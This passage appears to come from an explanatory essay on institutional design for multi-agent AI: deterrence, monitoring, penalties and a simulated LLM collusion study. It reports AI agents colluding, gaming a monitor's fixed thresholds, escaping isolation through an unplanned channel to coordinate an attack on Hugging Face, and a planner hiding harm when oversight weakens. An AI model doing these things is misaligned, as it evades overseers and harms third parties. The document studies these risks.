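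Mutual checks work only if at least one part can recognise the fault, like the safety lead in the sepsis experiment. The staff could give the coffee system such a part by adding a second language model to compare each grower's letter with the completed form. This model could detect that the form had left out the grower's debts.

### Rules for a network of agents

A single organisation can impose vetoes and roles on a system it controls, but an assembled system might also form without anyone designing the whole. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, set out the patchwork AGI hypothesis, on which general ability first appears in a network of agents that each lack it. In their example, one agent assigns the work for a financial report, another finds company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth runs code to analyse them. None of them could produce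 the report alone. They expect businesses to favour such networks because the best models cost too much for most tasks and specialists are cheaper. A network might become generally capable without anyone noticing, since there would be no single system to test.

Tomašev and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no single model came close to having all the abilities a general intelligence needs. General models have since filled many of the gaps, so a network of limited agents now seems less likely to reach general intelligence before a single model does. Their proposals matter either way, because general agents will also trade and work with one another.

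Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection: rules for the market in which the agents deal with one another, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. The market would be what *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) calls a "sandbox economy", which can be more or less open to the outside world. A sealed one is good for experiments, but its agents couldn't buy real goods, so Tomašev and colleagues prefer one with controlled links to the outside. Agents would put down a deposit before taking on risky work and lose it if an overseer found that they had been malicious or negligent. They would also pay for the harm they impose on others. For example, an agent that filled a shared database with near-duplicates would pay a high fee because this makes everyone's searches worse.

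A charge like this could keep the valley's mill open. Suppose each cancellation saves the importer $500, and the mill's closure would cost the 19 remaining farms $5,000 each. If a regulator charged the importer $95,000 for the cancellation that closed the mill, the planner would stop at ten cancellations. The only information the planner would need about the mill is the charge for closing it, although the regulator would need much more.

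Tomašev and colleagues say that agents "must all be individually aligned" even with such rules in place. They also see several ways the rules could fail. Safety checks cost money, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. Agents may learn to stay just below the level that sets off an alarm. Someone, or possibly the network itself, could take control of the central machinery and switch off the protections or use them as a weapon.

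In a direct reply, *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) rely more heavily on penalties because they doubt that training can guarantee what an agent will do under pressure. They propose a public list of rules and penalties, enforced by software that monitors the agents' visible actions. If the penalties are right, obeying is each agent's best choice "regardless of internal preferences". Tomašev and colleagues would instead keep some alarm thresholds secret so that agents cannot aim just below them. A system could use both ideas, as tax offices do when they publish their penalties but not how they choose whom to audit.

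For an agent that cares only about profit, the condition for deterrence is simple:

p × S ≥ G

Here G is what the agent gains by breaking the rule, p is the chance that the monitor catches the violation, and S is the penalty. If the gain is $1,000 and the monitor catches one violation in four, the penalty must be at least $4,000. If the agent learns to hide its violations and the monitor catches only one in twenty, the penalty must be at least $20,000, which may be more than the agent can pay.

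A companion paper, *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), tested the idea by simulating markets in which two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly decided how much of two products to make. The firms could not send each other messages, but they could divide the market by each specialising in one product. The researchers ran 90 simulations without rules, 90 with a ban on collusion in the prompt, and 90 with monitoring, warnings, fines and suspensions.

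| Level of collusion | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Strong or severe | 71% | 69% | 24% |

The written ban made little difference overall, and pairs of firms running GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. Enforcement reduced average collusion in all six pairings of models. But the monitor and the researchers used the same two signs of collusion, concentrated markets and specialised firms, so the firms may have learned to avoid those signs without competing more. Total profits fell by 16%, which is consistent with more competition, though the fines could explain some of the drop. The researchers acknowledge that fixed thresholds encourage this kind of gaming and that a market of two firms is very simple.

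*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) is more sceptical about designing better rules. It reports that outcomes changed dramatically when agents with the same instructions took their turns in a different order. The order of turns is itself part of the arrangement, so arranging agents well is still worth trying. But a rule that worked in one order needs to be tested again before anyone relies on it in another.

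### What people bring to their institutions

Most of these proposals borrow from human institutions. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that societies rely on lasting roles and norms, "not on individual virtue". A courtroom works because the judge, lawyers and jury have defined roles, whoever fills them. Evans and colleagues suggest that AI systems could check one another in the same way, within institutions that still include people. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination.

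Good institutions reduce how much virtue each member needs, but they have rarely been made up entirely of people with none. Suppose every payment needs two signatures, and one clerk in twenty would join a fraud. Two clerks picked at random would both be willing only about one time in 400. If every clerk would join, the second signature adds no protection. Copies of one AI model are closer to the second case, because if one copy would join, the other probably would too.

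People also notice wrongs that no rule covers. A clerk who knew the valley might phone someone before posting the eleventh cancellation, even if the company had never considered the mill. Some institutions change what people care about as well as what they can do without being punished. *Governance by Design* (2026), which proposes 16 institutions for societies of AI agents, points out that human societies need schools and cultural traditions as well as markets and courts.

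Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, examines the analogy through scientific publishing. Researchers review one another's papers partly out of professional obligation. AI agents have no such obligation, can produce papers much faster, and have less reason to protect their reputations if their operators can replace them. Törnberg suggests that operators should earn credits when their agents review papers, and use those credits to submit their own. But it is much harder to reward reviewers for caring whether a paper is true than for producing a review. The scheme might encourage superficial reviews, so somebody would have to check the reviews too.

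Törnberg therefore treats principles from human institutions as hypotheses to test on matched groups of agents. Agents can also develop informal institutions that nobody wanted. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were supposed to work in isolation on cybersecurity tests. They found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up tasks and developed their own conventions. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

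Software has some advantages over people as a member of an institution. Nobody can bribe a fixed program, engineers can log every message, and an agent without access to a file can't read it out of curiosity. These advantages are greatest for simple parts with narrow permissions, such as the coffee system's predictor, and smallest for agents that can find a channel their operators overlooked.

### When good behaviour is not enough

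Vetoes, mutual checks and penalties can all produce good behaviour in situations that their designers foresaw and can observe, and they can do so without producing good values. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) acknowledges this and does not try to make modules "want" to be aligned. It gives the example of property rights, which make theft more expensive than trade but do not make people less greedy.

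An arrangement could in principle produce good values too. Tomašev and colleagues accept List and Pettit's view that a group can have motives its members lack. A charity might feed people efficiently even if every employee worked there only for the salary. The coffee system would have such a goal only if the growers' welfare guided its search for plans, as well as ruling some out. A weight on growers' income would bring the system closer, but its concern for growers would then come from a number the staff typed in, not from the checks around the planner.

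The difference between a penalty and a goal can be invisible for years. After the frost, paying the growers at once costs the importer $30,000 more than waiting until they are desperate, and leaves them $50,000 better off. Suppose a regulator fines importers $50,000 for waiting, and compare a planner that only minimises cost with one that also values each dollar of growers' income at 80 cents:

| | Regulator catches 90% of cases | Regulator catches 30% of cases |
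|---|---|---|
| Expected fine for waiting | $45,000 | $15,000 |
| Planner that only minimises cost | pays at once | waits |
| Planner that also values growers' income | pays at once | pays at once |

While enforcement is strong, the growers have no practical reason to prefer one planner to the other. They gain one when inspections become rare or the system becomes capable enough to influence how often it is caught. A system that only minimises cost would then gain by hiding the harm, so the fine would give less protection the more capable the system was. But the second planner's concern is also narrow. Neither planner would give any weight to workers losing their wages if the mill closed.
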